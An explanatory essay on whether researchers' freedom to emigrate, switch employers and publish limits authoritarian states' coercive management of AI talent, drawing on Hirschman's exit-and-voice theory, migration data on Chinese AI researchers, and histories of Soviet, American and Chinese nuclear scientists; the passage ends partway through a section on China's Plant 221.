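# Researcher mobility as a constraint on authoritarian control of AI talent

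## How the freedom to leave could limit a state's control of researchers

Researcher mobility is a researcher's ability to emigrate, change employer or publish to an outside audience. Governments that want a new technology need people who can build it, and some have kept those people by taking away their mobility. A physicist who designed bombs in a Soviet closed city (a town built around secret work, with restricted entry, exit and communication) had only one possible employer, could not emigrate and had no foreign readers. An AI researcher in Beijing or Moscow today may have a long list of public papers, former classmates at American companies and a job offer from one of those companies.

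An official who threatens an AI researcher may lose the researcher, while one who threatens a physicist risks only some grudging work. Mobility could therefore limit coercive management, which means getting work from people by threat, confinement or political pressure rather than by pay, interest and professional freedom. The idea is older than it may seem, but rulers who feared losing people have often stopped them from leaving instead of treating them better.

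### What each kind of mobility lets a researcher refuse

Emigration lets a researcher reject the government itself, including its laws, secrecy orders and political demands. It is also the hardest move to make, since it can mean leaving behind parents, a language and a professional circle, and it requires permission from a second government, which may refuse a visa.

Researchers who can change employers can refuse a particular boss, project or salary without leaving the country. Someone who dislikes military work, for example, can take a job improving a shopping app. But changing employers doesn't protect researchers from a demand that the state makes of every employer, and it is impossible where the state is the only employer, as it was in Soviet nuclear weapons work.

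Of the three, publishing is the one the other two depend on. A laboratory in another country can only make an offer to someone whose ability it can judge, and it judges by reading papers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes the career of Yang Zhilin, who finished a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and led widely cited papers with some of the field's best-known names. In 2023 Yang went back to China and founded Moonshot AI, which has since raised more than a billion dollars. Anyone could read Yang's work, whereas a bomb designer of equal talent had no such public record. A state that forbids publication therefore makes it harder for researchers to leave, even if it never restricts their passports.

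### Exit, voice and the rulers who lose people

The standard terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman. People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. His third term, loyalty, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives their complaints time to have an effect.

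Leaving and protesting can interfere with each other. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asks why people would get into trouble by protesting if they can always move away from a place that has become unpleasant. He adds that people who leave for this reason are not trying to improve the community they leave, and that any effect on it is a side effect. The researchers with the best foreign offers are often the ones whose complaints a minister would have to hear, and once they have gone, their quieter colleagues deal with the minister without them.

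Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, applied the argument to governments and found that eighteenth-century writers had already made it about money. Montesquieu admired the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Because rulers could no longer easily seize such wealth, he thought, they had to govern more wisely than they might have wished. Adam Smith observed that capital, unlike land, can leave a country, and that its owner will move it to escape a tax collector who pries too much. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot made a similar argument about people. He hoped that European governments would have to become just and enlightened now that the oppressed could escape to America. AI researchers combine the two cases, because their capital is expertise that they take with them when they leave.

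Hirschman was less optimistic than his predecessors about exit as a restraint on rulers, and his reasons also apply to researchers. In his own day, owners of capital moved it abroad to escape land reform and taxes on the rich as readily as to escape tyranny. Exit therefore restrains whatever policies mobile people dislike. He also thought it obvious that the emigration of dissenters strengthens an authoritarian regime in the short run, which is why such regimes sometimes deport their opponents. A threat to leave therefore works only for someone the rulers want to keep. Many talented researchers are both useful and politically troublesome, and the theory does not settle which matters more to the security services.

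A state that fears losing people may try to persuade them to stay or may stop them from leaving. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 people per thousand each year, mostly to Britain, and in 1958 its politicians responded with a national economic plan meant to give people reasons to stay. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open whether the plan or a weaker British economy caused the decline. East Germany was also losing people, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to keep them in.

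In the same article, Hirschman notes that scholars of slavery, including H. J. Nieboer, had explained forced labour by the presence of open land. Where workers could easily leave and farm for themselves, lords had a reason to force them to stay. On this view, people with good alternatives are more likely to be coerced, and a state would be most likely to confiscate the passports of the researchers who could most easily leave.

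Leaving tends to reduce protest, but there is at least one major exception. In his 1993 essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman found that mass flight and mass demonstrations reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989 and together brought down the regime.

### The argument as a chain

Applied to AI, the argument that mobility restrains authoritarian states has four premises and a conclusion. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them.

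1. Frontier AI needs scarce people.
2. These people have good alternatives.
3. Coercion makes the alternatives more attractive.
4. The state cannot close the exits cheaply.
5. So coercion costs the state capability.

The argument that skilled AI researchers are scarce rests largely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and by working beside others, and which papers and blueprints do not fully convey. If only a few thousand people know how to keep a very large training run from going wrong, losing fifty of them would harm a state's AI work. The argument would fail if a laboratory lost much of its senior staff and still produced its next model on time and to the same standard, if new graduates could fill the gaps within a year or so, or if AI systems could do most of the research.

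MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that 53 percent of the top researchers in its sample worked in a different country from the one where they took their first degree, so a foreign job was a real option for many people. But that option depends partly on other governments. MacroPolo also calculated that if the United States cancelled the visas and immigration status of every such researcher from China and all of them went home, China's number of top researchers would more than double. If many countries closed their borders, the second premise, that researchers have alternatives abroad, would be false even if the authoritarian state did nothing.

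The third premise, about motives, has mixed historical support. According to a talk by David Zweig, who studies Chinese students abroad, barely a third of the students who left China in the two decades after 1978 came back, and only 3 percent of those who paid their own way did (Harvard Gazette, 2010). As the premise predicts, returns weakened further after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the government looked for "class enemies" among students abroad. But the number of returnees (people who studied or worked abroad and then went home to work) rose steeply after 2000, and Zweig said political change was not the reason, since there had been little. Repression seems to push people away, but enough opportunity seems able to outweigh it. The premise would be wrong if, after a crackdown, researchers left and stayed away no more than before, or no more than researchers from comparable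 countries that had no crackdown.

Exit controls are state measures that limit a person's freedom to leave the country. They include travel approval, where a person must ask the state or an employer before each trip abroad, and exit bans, which are official orders that forbid a named person to leave. China introduced controls on some of its AI workers in 2025 and 2026. Such controls could do harm through missed conferences, broken collaborations, resentful staff and, above all, people abroad deciding not to come back. If controls stayed in force for years and none of these harms affected hiring or results, the fourth premise would be wrong.

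The conclusion is hard to test. A coercive state that builds an excellent model does not refute it, because the same state might have built a better one, or built it sooner, with freer researchers. Better evidence against it would be two laboratories with similar money and computing power that produce equally good work, even though one is under much heavier political pressure. If capability falls under coercion, mobility may not be the reason. Coercion may damage work even when nobody can leave, as the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues about nuclear programmes in which leaders trampled on their scientists' professional pride.

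The effect could also be small even if every premise holds. A government may know that coercion delays its progress by a few months and consider that delay acceptable.

### How a rule that keeps people in can keep others out

Exit controls can discourage researchers abroad from returning home. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher values a job at home at 100 and the present job abroad at 90. With open borders, the researcher goes home. Now suppose the home country can forbid its researchers to leave. The researcher sees a 20 percent chance of later wanting to leave, and would lose 60 if forbidden to. The expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the home job is now worth 100 − 12 = 88, and the researcher stays abroad.

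The expectation alone changed this person's decision, without anyone stopping them at an airport. With these values, the decision changes once the perceived chance of wanting to leave exceeds one in six (10 divided by 60). A single well-publicised exit ban might therefore change the decisions of a good number of people by making them think harder about what could go wrong.

By the same arithmetic, a state can bring the researcher home with a raise worth slightly more than 2. If the chance of wanting to leave is 50 percent, the expected loss is 30 and the raise has to exceed 20. A state can therefore offset mild controls with a small raise, but it needs a much larger raise to offset harsh or unpredictable ones.

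Exit controls do keep some researchers in the country. Suppose they hold 200 who would otherwise emigrate, but deter 300 abroad from returning because they fear they couldn't leave again. The state then has 100 fewer researchers than it would without the controls, and the 200 it kept would rather be elsewhere. If the controls deterred only 50, the state would gain 150, at least by headcount. Deterred return matters less to a country that has few skilled emigrants or no longer needs them.

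Migration research has measured a parallel effect for the opposite kind of barrier, the entry visa. In *The Effect of Visas on Migration Processes*, Czaika and de Haas (2017) point out that entry restrictions may cut departures as well as arrivals, so their effect on net migration is uncertain in theory. Their data support this. They summarised the work in *Visas reduce immigration… and return* (2014), reporting that visa requirements lower both immigration and return migration and push migrants into permanent settlement. Migrants who doubt they could re-enter do not risk going home, just as the researcher in the example above does not risk going home for fear of being unable to leave again. In both cases people avoid a move they may be unable to undo, but the size of the visa effect cannot be assumed to apply to exit controls.

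Chinese leaders seem to have understood in the 1990s that people would be more willing to return if they were free to leave. After the loss of talent that followed 1989, the government promised returnees that they could go abroad again. Chiculture's *China's Overseas Students* gives the slogan the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted: support study abroad, encourage homecoming, allow free movement. The promise of free movement was meant to make the encouragement to come home believable.

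### Measuring who moves

Most figures on AI researchers use authors at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference, as a sample of the field's top people. Studies have used four kinds of measure, which can lead to different conclusions.

The simplest measure is a count of researchers by the country where they work. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), 41 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, 27 percent worked in China and 46 percent in the United States.

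A retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from a country who now work in that country. The United States still had a much higher rate than China in 2025, at 89 percent against 69. But China retained more researchers in total, because 57 percent of the sample had their first degree from China and only 13 percent from the United States. Researchers who took their first degree in China and now work there made up about 39 percent of the whole sample (69 percent of 57), compared with about 12 percent for the United States (89 percent of 13). A country with a large enough supply of graduates can therefore tolerate a high rate of departure and still employ more researchers than any other.

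Yearly counts of moves are the most useful data here, since they could show a jump after a new law or an arrest. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) followed the careers of over 1.6 million technical AI professionals and found that the share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent by 2025, but its data leave out China's domestic workforce. The Carnegie Endowment reports a net loss of 1,729 researchers for China in 2025, but that number adds up moves from whole careers, not just from that year. It roughly matches the gap between the 57 percent of the sample who studied in China and the 41 percent who work there.

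The fourth method is to follow one group over time. Sheehan and Zhuang went back to a random sample of papers from NeurIPS 2019, found the 100 authors who had a first degree from China and were then at American institutions, and looked up where they were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Following the same people avoids a problem with yearly samples, which include different people each time. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, so its authors are now a broader group, and a shift in national shares may partly reflect who has started to submit. But the group followed is small (the 87 percent could easily be off by six or seven points), and it excludes younger people who never left China. That exclusion is serious because China's retention rate rose from 57 to 69 percent between 2022 and 2025,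 and it could have done so without a single researcher returning.

The counting method also affects the figures. MacroPolo placed 34 percent of the Chinese-origin researchers in its 2019 sample in China, based on their physical location. Sheehan and Zhuang used the same sample and put 37 percent at Chinese institutions. A researcher in a Chinese company's Californian office counts as in the United States by the first method and at a Chinese institution by the second. Only the first method shows whether Chinese border police could stop that person from leaving China.

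All these studies define a Chinese-origin researcher as one whose first degree is from a university in China, whatever their citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang call this a rough proxy. It counts a Malaysian graduate of Peking University as Chinese and a student from Shanghai who went to college in Michigan as American. This is harmless in a study of universities but a real defect in a study of exit controls, because a person's exposure to those controls depends on their passport, current location and relatives at home, none of which a diploma records. Full career histories help somewhat. The Hoover Institution used them in its 2026 update on the researchers behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to identify who had ever held a post outside China, but such histories still do not show citizenship.

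Counts of researchers' moves do not show why they moved. When a Chinese scientist leaves the United States for Beijing, attraction to China is only one possible reason. Some of those who left were escaping pressure from a democracy. In a survey summarised by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, 72 percent of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Sheehan and Zhuang add visa delays, scarce flights and the fact that researchers can now do leading AI work in China in their own language.

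Retention figures are just as ambiguous. The Carnegie Endowment says China's higher retention is likely due to a booming job market at home and tighter American visa rules. The figures count a graduate who turned down Stanford for a better salary in Hangzhou the same way as one who was refused an American visa or one whose employer would not approve travel.

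## Soviet nuclear scientists in closed cities and prison institutes

Retention figures for today's AI researchers do not show why people stay, but the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa stayed in his country because the government forced him to. He had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years, ran a new laboratory there and visited home almost every year. At the end of September 1934, as he prepared to return to England from one of these visits, Soviet officials told him he could not leave.

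### Kapitsa and the cost of keeping him

The state had tried persuasion first. Officials had offered Kapitsa attractive conditions at home since the late 1920s, and Stalin sent him a similar promise in 1931. Nikita Khrushchev later recalled that Stalin's instructions for 1934 were to plead with Kapitsa and take his passport only as a last resort. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, used Kapitsa's archive and found no document to confirm that Stalin made the decision, though the behaviour of the ministers involved suggests he did. The departure of another physicist, George Gamow, may have prompted the decision. Gamow had gone abroad for a conference in October 1933 and stayed there, which gave officials reason to fear that Kapitsa would eventually do the same.

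At first, the state got very little from confining Kapitsa. He had no equipment, so the government built him an institute in Moscow and bought copies of his Cambridge apparatus. He returned to research only in the autumn of 1936. In a letter to a deputy premier, he compared the government to someone who takes a neighbour's violin and spends two years hammering nails into a wall with it. Confinement made him miserable and kept him from research for two years, but within about a year of getting his apparatus he discovered that liquid helium can flow without friction, work that later brought him a Nobel Prize.

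In 1936 *Pravda* attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin for publishing in foreign languages. Long trips abroad became almost impossible, and by 1938 Soviet scientists had lost contact with their foreign colleagues. In September 1936 the Academy of Sciences wrote to the chemist Vladimir Ipatieff, who had been abroad for six years, and demanded that he come home. He stayed in the United States, where Gamow had also settled. Both men had their own reasons, and nothing proves that Kapitsa's detention kept them away, but they knew from his case that a scientist who visited home might not be allowed to leave again.

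Since Kapitsa could not leave, he complained. His archive holds 45 letters to Stalin and about 50 to each of several ministers. He based his arguments on usefulness, never on rights. When police arrested the theorist Vladimir Fock in 1937, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin, and Fock was free within days. Lev Landau, the leading theorist at Kapitsa's own institute, spent a year in prison before Kapitsa's letters got him out. Others he pleaded for stayed in prison. In Hirschman's terms, this was voice without exit. When it worked, it was because the state wanted what Kapitsa and his friends could produce.

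It worked less well against Lavrenty Beria, who had become head of the secret police in 1938. After Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a Special Committee to build an atomic bomb. Its nine members included only two scientists, Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. In October and November 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria held the conductor's baton but did not understand the score, and he asked to resign. Kapitsa objected to Beria's heavy hand and to the policy of copying the Americans, as the historian David Holloway explained in The New York Review of Books in 1990. Kozhevnikov suspects that he also wanted to run the project himself. The letters do not support the later legend that he refused to build the bomb on moral grounds.

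Stalin let Kapitsa leave the atomic bomb project in December 1945. The punishment came eight months later, when a decree removed him from his institute and from the state oxygen agency he headed. A commission that included several of his scientific opponents had condemned his method of making industrial oxygen. He lost his Moscow home, which stood on the institute's land, and continued small experiments at his country house. In January 1950 he lost his last university post, apparently because he had stayed away from the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. He got the institute back only in 1955 and did not return to Cambridge until 1966.

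In a well-known story, Beria asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa and Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." Holloway tells it in his essay without giving a source, so it is best treated as an anecdote. The documents do show that the state shut Kapitsa, one of its finest physicists, out of his own institute for most of a decade and still tested a bomb in August 1949. The state could do without even a scientist of very rare ability if enough other good ones remained.

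### How a closed city worked

Many Soviet nuclear scientists lived in Sarov. In April 1946 the government created KB-11, a design bureau for the atomic bomb, headed by the physicist Yuli Khariton and the administrator Pavel Zernov. They chose Sarov, a small town around a former monastery some 400 kilometres east of Moscow, because it was remote, surrounded by forest, and had a wartime munitions factory ready for use.

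Scientific leaders requested recruits by name, and security officers then examined each candidate's relatives, foreign contacts and wartime record. The candidate's consent mattered less. Andrei Sakharov, who later designed the hydrogen bomb and then became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* that he turned down two offers of nuclear work, in 1946 and 1947, but was assigned to it in 1948 without being asked. Young graduates had even less say, because Soviet law required them to take the first job the state assigned them.

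In 1947 the authorities fenced off the whole district and removed it from maps and from the surrounding region's records. Sakharov described two rows of barbed wire with a strip of raked earth between them that would show a runaway's footprints. Residents needed one pass to enter or leave the town and another to enter the laboratories. Sarov's cover names over the years included Gorky-130 and Arzamas-16, the second taken from a real town in the region. Residents gave relatives a numbered postal address that did not reveal where they lived, and censors read the letters.

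Travel limits were strictest at the start. Until the mid-1950s, most residents of the closed cities could not leave even for a holiday, and the state paid them extra for spending it there. Scientists did travel to Moscow and to test sites for work, but weapons designers could not go abroad. Sakharov first left the Soviet Union in his late sixties.

In return, the state offered a standard of living that few Soviet citizens could imagine in 1946, when parts of the country were in famine. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946), written after a meeting that January, records Stalin's view that the country had suffered greatly but could still let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. In Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), still the standard history, Lev Altshuler, an explosives physicist at Sarov, recalls that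 leading researchers there earned large salaries and their families had no worries about food or goods. After the first successful test, the most senior people received cars, country houses, large sums of money and free travel for life within the Soviet Union.

Other residents of the closed zone got none of this. Prisoners built much of Sarov, and the scientists watched columns of them march to work under guard each morning. According to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the atomic project had its own secret network of labour camps. Many inmates were Soviet citizens whom the Germans had captured or deported for forced labour. The Soviet government then treated them as criminals for having worked for the enemy.

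The same arrangement spread to the plants that made the bomb's materials. By the end of the Soviet period about 600,000 people lived and worked in the nuclear cities. Five of the largest still have fences:

| Town today | Soviet cover name | Founded | Main work | Population, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | closed from 1946–47 | bomb design | 93,493 |
| Ozyorsk | Chelyabinsk-65 | 1947 | plutonium | 75,395 |
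| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | 1947 | bomb assembly | 47,994 |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | 1949 | uranium and plutonium | 104,982 |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | 1950 | plutonium | 80,081 |

Scientists in Sarov were therefore both captive and privileged. The state confined and frightened its designers, but it also gave them interesting work, good colleagues and plenty to eat. The town is an awkward test of coercive management because the designers' output cannot be credited to coercion alone.

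### Prisoners at the drawing board

The prison institutes were closer to pure coercion. By the early 1930s, the secret police were putting arrested engineers to work in their own specialities. The Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia describes a design bureau inside a Leningrad detention centre in 1931 and 1932, whose imprisoned architects worked on the secret police's headquarters. Another bureau, in the city's Kresty prison, designed artillery. The system's best-known prisoner, Andrei Tupolev, led the design of a successful wartime bomber while under arrest.

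Prisoners in these institutes could eat properly and might be freed if they designed something useful, but if they refused, they could be sent back to a camp and die there. The state needed to offer them very little because the alternative was so bad.

The atomic project had its own prison institute, Laboratory B, which opened in 1946 on Lake Sungul in the Urals. It studied the biological effects of radiation and the chemistry of radioactive waste. *German Specialists in Soviet Atomic Project* (Guskova, 2012) lists among its staff both German specialists and Soviet citizens who had spent the war in Germany and later received prison sentences for it. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, who headed the radiobiology department, belonged to the second group. He had worked in Berlin for some twenty years when Soviet troops arrested him there in 1945. The police then sent him to a labour camp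 in Kazakhstan, where he nearly died of hunger before anyone thought of using him as a scientist. He survived, but with permanently damaged eyesight.

At its peak, Laboratory B had nearly 300 employees. They developed the first Soviet methods for separating strontium-90, caesium-137 and other radioactive products from reactor waste, but won none of the Stalin Prizes that went to other parts of the project. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, thinks the laboratory existed mainly to find some use for people in secret police custody. Because it had low priority from the start, its record is weak evidence about whether prisoners do worse science. The camp in Kazakhstan is better evidence that imprisonment wasted talent, since a leading geneticist nearly died there before he had done any work for the state.

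### The German specialists

In May 1945 the Soviet atomic project sent close to 40 scientists to Germany to look for equipment, uranium and people. Its only laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, so work in Moscow must have nearly stopped for two months.

Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory in Berlin, agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union. On 21 May he flew to Moscow, believing he would sign an agreement about a new institute. Ten minutes after he left for the airport, about a hundred soldiers came to his laboratory and told everyone to pack. The interpreter who met him in Moscow asked why he hadn't brought his children. Nikolaus Riehl, a uranium chemist who spoke fluent Russian, met two Soviet physicists in secret-police uniforms who invited him to Berlin for a few days of talks. "The few days lasted for 10 years," he wrote. Gustav Hertz, who won the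 1925 Nobel Prize in physics, went more willingly because he doubted that he could compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, a secret assessment from January 1957, also found that some scientists volunteered and that the Soviets took others against their will.

Riehl's group worked at Elektrostal, near Moscow, where it turned uranium powder into pure metal for the first reactors. It learned of a better purification method from a Russian translation of the American government's published report on the bomb, and had the method ready by June 1946. Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour in 1949. Hertz worked on gaseous diffusion near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. This process concentrates the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb by forcing uranium gas through thousands of porous membranes.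 When the first Soviet diffusion plant produced nothing in 1948, the authorities brought in Hertz and two other Germans to help find out why. One of the two, Peter Thiessen, worked out with a Soviet colleague how to protect the pipes against corrosion. In 1951 Hertz shared a Stalin Prize with two others, one of them a former convict, for the theory of controlling such a plant.

Von Ardenne's case shows how the prospect of leaving affected what work captives would do. In August 1945, Beria told him that his institute must build an atomic bomb. Von Ardenne reasoned that anyone who built the bomb would never see Germany again, so he proposed that the Germans enrich uranium while the Russians designed the weapon. Beria's committee agreed after half an hour. The Soviet Union thus lost whatever he might have contributed to the bomb's design. That may not have been a great loss, since his method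 of separating uranium with magnets gave disappointing results for years, and a Soviet team under Lev Artsimovich got a similar machine working first.

The Germans could bargain hard over their working conditions but not over leaving. When Hertz's equipment went to another institute, by mistake or by design, he warned that without it the work would stay at the level of 1900. Supplies soon improved. At Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, a group of Germans signed two-year contracts in 1946. In 1948 the authorities fenced in their laboratory and refused to let them go home. Two of them, Karl-Heinrich Riewe and a Dr Renger, went on strike. The police arrested both for sabotage, and Riewe received 25 years in labour camps.

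Most of the rest went home in the mid-1950s, after the state had kept them away from secret work for a time so that their knowledge would go out of date. Hertz left in 1954 and Riehl in 1955. The delay plainly failed in the case of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the project had taken from a prisoner-of-war camp. Zippe had helped to develop a small, fast centrifuge for enriching uranium. The Soviets held him in Kiev, away from the laboratory, for two years before releasing him in 1956. He soon found that he was ahead of everyone in the West, filed a patent, and repeated his experiments at the University of Virginia. According to Oleynikov, European, Japanese, Pakistani and Iraqi enrichment efforts all drew on the work of Zippe and his team leader, Max Steenbeck.

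The captive scientists' contribution is harder to measure. Oleynikov estimates that German resources as a whole saved the Soviet project up to five years, but the best-supported part of that estimate concerns uranium. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. The search teams brought back about 300 tons of uranium compounds, enough for the first experimental reactor, which needed 46 tons of uranium, and for the first load of the first plutonium reactor, which needed 150. Kurchatov thought this saved a year. The German scientists sped up enrichment and trained younger Soviet colleagues, but they did not design the bomb.

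### Why captivity did not stop the work

The usual explanation begins with patriotism. The Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people in a war, and its former ally now had the atomic bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway argues that many Soviet physicists treated the project as a continuation of that war. They did not have to be persuaded that the country should have a bomb. Much of the evidence comes from memoirs written decades later, by people who had reason to remember conviction more readily than fear. But Sakharov, who by then had good reason to disown the project, also wrote that he had believed in it. Patriotism cannot explain why the German scientists worked well for a state that had just defeated their own. Their reasons were food parcels for relatives, prize money and the hope of going home.

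The scientists certainly worked in fear. According to a famous story, Beria drew up the honours list after the first test by asking what he would have done to each man if it had failed. Those he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those he would have imprisoned for the longest terms received the Order of Lenin. Holloway repeats the story and warns that it may be apocryphal, but it does reflect how the scientists felt. Nobody can measure what fear added to their output, because we can't observe how Sarov would have performed without it.

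Physicists also had more intellectual freedom than almost any other Soviet scientists. In August 1948 the biologist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, got genetics condemned as bourgeois science. Ideologues prepared a similar meeting for physics in March 1949, with Landau and Kapitsa among the targets. The authorities postponed it and never held it, and Kozhevnikov thinks that Kurchatov probably intervened. Stalin supposedly told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, since "we can always shoot them later", but the quotation is second-hand. The cancellation let Soviet physicists argue freely about physics and go on using relativity and quantum mechanics without first apologising for them, although they could not question their own confinement.

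The leaders also knew in advance what result to expect. Soviet intelligence had given Kurchatov more than 200 reports on the American project in the early 1940s, and later a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design because that design was known to work. Kapitsa had wanted a cheaper Soviet route, which might have been better physics, but copying suited a frightened bureaucracy. Officials who could not follow the equations could still see whether a team was matching a result the Americans had already reached. Espionage therefore removed much of the harm of coercion, if coercion does most harm to work whose outcome nobody can check.

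Soviet nuclear work still required some invention. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon of Sakharov's own design in 1953, and Steenbeck's group built a centrifuge that was ahead of anything in the West. In March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with the news that the centrifuge project would end unless his team showed a successful separation by 1 April, which it did on 21 March. Captive scientists could evidently be original, at least when they had decent equipment and a well-defined goal.

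Equipment mattered a great deal, and the state devoted enormous resources to it. The first diffusion plant contained 6,200 machines, and when it broke down, the project replaced nearly 5,000 leaking compressors. Guth, Luescher and Richers (2018) attribute the record speed of the Soviet bomb to a combination of home-grown physics, captive Germans, intelligence, military industry and the Gulag. With all of these to draw on, the government could absorb the project's many inefficiencies. For example, because two ministries were feuding, the project built a heavy-water plant in the Arctic city of Norilsk, where contaminated ammonia filled the equipment with foam. The plant never ran properly, and the state dismantled it after 1962.

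A physicist who disliked Beria had nobody else to work for, so the most he could do was put less into the work. Landau, by common consent one of the best theorists then alive, seems to have done that. He carried out the calculations he was asked to do for the project, and his colleague Isaak Khalatnikov recalled that Landau stopped as soon as Stalin was dead and he no longer felt afraid. The state had got years of useful work from him without ever getting his enthusiasm.

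These explanations overlap too much for anyone to say which mattered most. Accounts also tend to overlook the scientists' earlier training abroad. Khariton had trained at Cambridge in the 1920s with Kapitsa's help, as had several other leaders of the atomic project, while Kapitsa was still free to travel and invite them. The people who ran the sealed laboratories had learned much of their physics when the borders were open, and the state relied partly on that knowledge.

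### Los Alamos and the man who left

The United States also put its bomb designers behind a fence. From 1943, the scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, showed passes at a guarded gate and needed permission for longer trips. Censors read their letters. They all shared one mailing address, a post-office box in Santa Fe, and could not tell relatives what they were working on. Many disliked the rules, but nearly all accepted them while the war lasted.

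Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come from the University of Liverpool with the British team, left earlier. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb only in case Hitler got one. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not get one, and he asked to leave. The introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to quit the project for moral reasons.

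Rotblat had trouble leaving Los Alamos. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash disarmament movement, quotes his account that security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying, and that a box of his belongings vanished on the train journey home. An interview summary at Digital Commonwealth, an online archive in Massachusetts, adds that American authorities nearly stopped him from going and told him not to discuss his reasons. Los Alamos, too, treated a resignation as close to treason. But Rotblat returned to his university, kept working as a physicist and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, whereas Riewe, who had gone on strike, was sentenced to 25 years in labour camps.

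Those two cases lie at the extremes, and Rotblat had unusual advantages. He was a foreigner on loan from an allied government, with a job waiting in another country. Sakharov recorded no penalty for his two refusals, and Kapitsa lost his institute but not his liberty. But the range of possible punishments was far wider in the Soviet Union, and scientists there could not know beforehand how severely, if at all, they would be punished for refusing. At least in these few cases, the risk of refusing distinguishes the two systems better than confinement does.

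Within about a year of Japan's surrender, most of the senior scientists at Los Alamos had gone back to universities, and the laboratory had to offer better housing and more interesting research to rebuild its staff. By contrast, Khariton remained scientific head of Sarov until 1992.

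## Nuclear scientists in China and Iraq: a secret programme that worked and one that failed

The Soviet project could draw on spies, captured Germans and a vast arms industry, so its success is weak evidence about how captivity affects scientific work. China and Iraq had fewer of these resources. Both relied on a few Western-trained scientists and assigned them to secret work that they could not publish, discuss or easily leave. China tested a bomb in October 1964, while Iraq tried for a decade and never built one. Since both states held their scientists, captivity alone cannot explain why only China succeeded.

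### The returnees of the 1950s

The United States was the first government to hold Qian Xuesen against his will. Qian, an expert on aerodynamics, had moved there from China in 1935, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the air force on rockets. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. A year later the FBI accused him of having been a Communist, which he denied, and he lost his security clearance. When he decided to go home, officials detained him for two weeks and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years. For a time the government was trying to deport him as a Communist while forbidding him to leave because of what he knew.

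Qian had applied for American citizenship, and he went to work for China only after American officials came to suspect him. They delayed his departure in the hope that his knowledge would go out of date, as Soviet officials did with the centrifuge designer Gernot Zippe, but the delay failed in both cases. Qian went on teaching at the California Institute of Technology and wrote a textbook on control theory. In 1955 the United States let him go during talks in Geneva over Americans held in China, and the next year the Chinese government made him head of its first missile research academy.

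Most of the others returned voluntarily. Deng Jiaxian, who later led the theoretical design of the bomb, finished a doctorate at Purdue University in Indiana in 1950 and sailed for China nine days later. Guo Yonghuai gave up a professorship at Cornell to return in 1956. In 1999 China awarded medals to 23 people for their work on its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite, and 21 of them had studied or worked abroad. The early returnees can hardly have known that they would be building weapons, because China decided to seek a bomb only in January 1955. Their return is evidence that the new republic attracted them, but it doesn't show whether they would have chosen secret work.

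In August 1958 Deng told his wife, Xu Luxi, that he was changing jobs and could not tell her where he would be or what he would do. Chinese newspapers first named him as a bomb designer in June 1986, a month before he died. Wang Ganchang, a physicist who had trained in Berlin, worked under a false name for seventeen years. These scientists had used their mobility to return to China, where they then lost it entirely.

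### Plant 221

China's equivalent of Sarov was Plant 221, on a grassland more than 3,000 metres up in Qinghai province. In 1958 the authorities moved thousands of herders off the land and closed an area of over 1,000 square kilometres. The first staff lived in tents through winters far below freezing. During the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation, people at the plant swelled up from hunger. The Soviet state had fed its designers at Sarov well while the country starved, but at first the Chinese state could not do the same for the staff of Plant 221.

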